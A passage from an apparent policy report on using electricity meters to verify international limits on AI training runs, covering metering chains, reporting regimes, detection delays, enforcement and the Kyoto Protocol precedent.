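A fixed cap on the energy used in each training run would allow more capable models each year, but it would still slow progress at the frontier. EPRI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to computation growing by a factor of 12.6 a year, or about 2,000 over three years. Under the cap, only better chips and methods would contribute, and the three-year gain would be a factor of about 74. Without a cap, developers would reach that level in about 20 months, so after three years the cap would have delayed them by about 16 months.

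The delay would be longer if the cap also slowed the improvement of methods, as Gundlach and colleagues expect. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 a year, three years under the cap would produce a roughly 11-fold gain, which developers without a cap would reach in 11 months. The delay would then be about two years. That might be enough time to develop computation counters for AI chips, but not to install them widely.

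A fixed cap is also simpler to negotiate, and it would become more restrictive relative to what companies would otherwise build. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that trend continued without a treaty, the largest site a year from now would have more than twice the capacity allowed by a cap set at today's largest site.

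AI systems that do AI research could shorten the delay. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, software improvements kept accelerating with no growth in computing hardware or human staff, though Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, which a cap would make worse. But a cap on training would not stop companies from using other chips to run AI systems that do research, and those chips are doing more of this work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

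A cap on new training cannot remove capabilities that already take little compute to train or are available to download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. Training a model from scratch to a given capability also takes less compute as methods improve. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years if methods improved threefold a year, and 10²³ if they improved tenfold. A training run of 10²³ FLOP is below the threshold of every training ban in the treaty drafts.

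Distillation can reduce the computation needed to copy a capability much faster. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, attributes most of the recent gains in the efficiency of running models to distillation. A cap that prevented developers from training larger models would eventually limit these gains, because a distilled model needs a stronger one to learn from, but developers could keep distilling existing models. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

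## Who holds the meters, and what follows a breach

An electricity limit needs someone to read the meters and someone with the power to act on the readings. Utilities and governments already collect these readings for billing and statistics. Under a treaty, a foreign verifier would also need them, early enough to stop a training run.

### Existing meters and reports

A large data center already has a billing meter where it connects to the grid. The utility seals the case, so anyone who opens it leaves visible damage. The meter typically records a total every 15 to 60 minutes, and the best billing meters are accurate to about 0.2%. At a 1 GW site, 0.2% of a year's electricity is 17.5 GWh, enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 2.5 picojoules per FLOP.

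Billing meters could support a cap on energy use, but they are far too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' training detector, which needs at least two readings a second.

Governments collect far less detail than utilities do. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database once a year, but exempts sites used only for defense or civil protection. Many operators failed to report in the first round. A site just below the threshold could run about 500 H100s and perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two months without having to report.

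In *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) note that legal analysts read the EU's AI Act as requiring developers of general-purpose models to report each model's energy consumption. The figure can be the developer's own estimate. Tanner and colleagues also find that most other disclosure frameworks are voluntary, and that companies' methods differ too much for meaningful comparison.

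The United States is still preparing its first regular survey of data center energy use. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration launched three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies to take part (EIA, 2026). In November it proposed an annual survey of all data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses, each covering the previous year, and will publish only combined figures. The proposal leaves open whether companies must respond. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) had described the agency as moving toward a mandatory survey. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren requested hourly and peak consumption as well as annual totals.

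Companies may resist. Kearney reports that the agency halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

China's Energy Conservation Law requires organizations that use the energy equivalent of more than 10,000 tonnes of coal a year to file annual reports with the authorities. For an organization that uses only electricity, the threshold is about 81 GWh, or an average of 9 MW. As under the American and European rules, the reports go to the country's own government and not to foreign verifiers.

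### A metering chain that both sides can trust

A treaty could build on these arrangements, but the operator and its government should not control any step on which the verifier depends. One workable chain would have six steps:

1. **Placement.** Inspectors meter the cables into the computing halls and, as a cross-check, every source of supply. Baker and colleagues also suggest metering the distribution units that feed the servers, to count the hours in which chips are active.
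2. **Design.** Both governments approve a single simple, public design. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it, whereas inspectors can reliably image much simpler, older ones. A meter that takes a few readings a second could use the older kind.
3. **Installation.** The verifier owns and seals the meters. The operator may take apart a random sample to check for hidden functions, and cameras watch the rest.
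4. **Transmission.** A small computer at the site analyzes the readings and sends out only energy totals and alarms. The operator can check everything that leaves.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the totals with the operator's declared work and with the records of the utility and fuel suppliers.
6. **Inspection.** The treaty lists the events that entitle the verifier to inspect, such as a broken seal, missing readings, unexplained energy use, or a training rhythm at a site declared to run only inference.

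The list of triggers would let inspectors act without first accusing a government of cheating. No member of the whaling treaty formally accused the Soviet Union of cheating.

Ansari argues that the equipment does not have to withstand every attack by a state, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works to a similar standard. This standard makes the meters easier to build, but the treaty must then treat an unexplained broken seal as a serious matter in itself. Otherwise an operator could break the seal, train a model, and be held responsible only for the damage.

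### Trade secrets, power grids and military sites

Companies could object that detailed power readings could reveal business secrets to rivals, such as when a developer started a large training run, how many chips it used, and how often the run failed. Baker and colleagues propose following the IAEA's practice, in which inspectors read the logs at the site under the owner's supervision. Inspectors who came once a month could miss an entire run, but the on-site computer in the fourth step would be faster. Baker and colleagues note that a compliance test could report as little as "yes" or "no", with more detail only if the answer raised suspicion.

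Rerunning declared work creates a greater risk, because it requires the model, the code and the training data. Baker and colleagues would do this in a small cluster of computers under joint control. The verifier would supply and run the machines, while the operator guarded the building and searched people and equipment on the way out. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The tools still need a lot of work. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

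Governments would worry that meters help an enemy plan attacks on the power grid. Putting the main meters at the computing halls reduces this problem, since the verifier can read them without a map of the grid. The verifier would need grid data to search for undeclared sites, but the secure comparison that Harack and colleagues propose would limit what each side learns. Live readings could also show an attacker when a site was busiest, so the verifier might prefer daily totals unless an alarm went off.

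Military sites are the hardest case. An exemption like the EU's would let a government move a forbidden training run to a defense data center, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors into one. Harack and colleagues describe a compromise in which a state takes public responsibility for its military chips without revealing exactly where they are, and other states could check its claims through inspections on request. They also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can reach a data center without passing a missile base. If a state refused both measures, the verifier would have only a count of the chips the state had received.

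### How long a breach would go unnoticed

The value of a reading depends on when it arrives. The table shows what a verifier would have in time for three training runs that begin on January 1. The two shorter runs are the 10²⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP runs at Colossus 2 described earlier.

| Source of information | 100-day run | 26-day run | 38-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report, due the following May 15 as in the EU | 13 months after the run ends | 15 months after | 16 months after |
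| Bill at the end of January | 69 days before the end | 5 days after | A month after |
| Totals sent every day | 99 days before the end | 25 days before | Hours after |

Even a prompt reading helps only if it shows signs of a breach. The 26-day run would use about 590 GWh, but Colossus 2 would use the same amount running finished models at full power for those weeks. Under an annual energy allowance, the verifier might see nothing unusual until the operator exceeded the allowance months later. Fast readings could reveal the training much sooner, usually within a day, even if the operator disguised it.

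After the training run ends, the verifier can no longer undo the breach by shutting down the site, because the model can be copied elsewhere. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, which an ordinary 10 Gbps link can transfer in 27 minutes. Whoever has the copy can run it on far fewer chips than training required.

To gain time after training, Harack and colleagues propose that hardware at the site encrypt any model that leaves it, using one key from the operator and one from the verifier, so that neither could read the file alone. The verifier would release its key once the model had passed inspection. An operator caught breaking the limit would lose a model that might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But the hardware would have to detect every attempt to send the weights out, the operator might still run the model inside the site, and a secret data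 center would not have the hardware.

### From a query to a shutdown

Most suspicious readings will have innocent explanations, such as a faulty sensor or a customer's unusual workload. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts like those used under arms control treaties. It could then inspect the site more closely, ask to see more of the operator's records, and in an emergency demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. For repeated ambiguous breaches, the parties could impose partial penalties, so that a state could not commit a large violation through many small ones.

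A two-week precautionary shutdown would cost a 1 GW site about $900 million, based on the Carnegie researchers' estimate of what a data center earns. The verifier would therefore be reluctant to order one on a single doubtful reading, and the treaty might have to provide for compensation if the operator turned out to be innocent.

Within one country, a regulator can fine the operator, obtain a court order, or tell the utility to disconnect the site, as Gujarat's pollution regulator did with some of its worst polluters. A site with its own turbines could keep running, so officials would also have to cut off its fuel supply or lock its switches. But police can enforce such an order, and the company has no power to repeal the law behind it.

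Nobody has that authority between states. A foreign verifier can ask the host government to cut the power, but that government may have approved the training run. One technical answer is to build chips that work at full speed only with a regularly renewed license. If the verifier refused to renew it, the chips would slow down or stop, even on private power. Harack and colleagues mention a more speculative version in which each side could lower the other's maximum performance in small steps, much as countries retaliate with tariffs. Governments would be reluctant to let a rival slow or stop their AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but they doubt that current chips could resist a state's attempts to bypass the controls.

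### Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol

A treaty can measure a breach without being able to stop it, as happened with Canada under the Kyoto Protocol. Canada had agreed to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011, the government announced that it would leave the treaty, and the environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Any member could leave on one year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect two weeks before the five-year period ended.

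The Kyoto Protocol had an unusually strong compliance system for an environmental treaty. If a country missed its target, the enforcement branch could require it to submit a plan, bar it from selling emission allowances, and deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next target for each excess tonne. It could not impose fines. Canada would have needed to buy allowances, so a ban on selling them would not have deterred it, and the deduction had no effect on a country that refused to accept another target. The final accounting for the period took place in 2015, after Canada had withdrawn.

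The same system worked better on Greece. In 2008 the enforcement branch suspended Greece from emissions trading because of problems with how it calculated its emissions. Greece corrected them and was reinstated seven months later. It wanted to remain in the market, and the problems were easy to fix.

An AI treaty that required one year's notice of withdrawal would give a departing state time for 14 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each at a site like Colossus 2. Negotiators could keep the limit and the meters in force during that year, but a state willing to leave might also expel the inspectors. Other members could then deny it chips and access to their markets, or resume their own training.

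The other parties' threat to resume training is a stronger deterrent if they can learn of a breach quickly. If the meters stop reporting on the first day of a 26-day run, a rival with a similar site can start its own run the next day and finish a day later. If the first evidence is an annual report, the violator may have a lead of more than a year. Live meters could therefore discourage a state from cheating to get ahead, even though nobody could force it to stop. But if the rival did respond by training, both states would have a model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

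### Three uses for the meter

The limit itself could be a cap on metered power. The strongest argument for such a cap is that a breach would be easy to establish. If a site may draw 100 MW and draws 130, the verifier does not need to know what the chips computed, which format they used or which model they trained. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about limits on how many chips an actor owns, which a verifier can check without examining how the chips are used. A power cap would share that advantage and be far less intrusive. Of the proposals discussed here, only the Continuations blog post makes electrical capacity the main limit, and only for new data centers. The drawback is that a power cap restricts inference and science along with training.

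Most technical proposals, including those of Wasil and colleagues and Baker and colleagues, would instead use electricity to check a limit stated in other units. The argument for this is that an operator who falsifies its software records must also make them agree with a meter it does not control. Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant sensors and trusted software needed for reliable readings from the chips themselves do not yet exist, while the verifier can add outside meters to existing buildings. Metering is a loose check, but the treaty can use other checks too. Scher and Thiergart point out, for example, that inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

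Meters are most conclusive when used to prove that chips are off, a use that Koopmanschap and Barten reserve as a last resort. The verifier then needs no conversion factor, declared workload or theory of what training looks like. It must still confirm that no other cable or battery supplies the hall and that the operator has not moved the chips to another building. Cameras at the doors and seals on the switches could establish both. An idle server with eight H100s draws 1.9 kW, so a sensitive meter on each row of racks would show if the operator had left even one server on.
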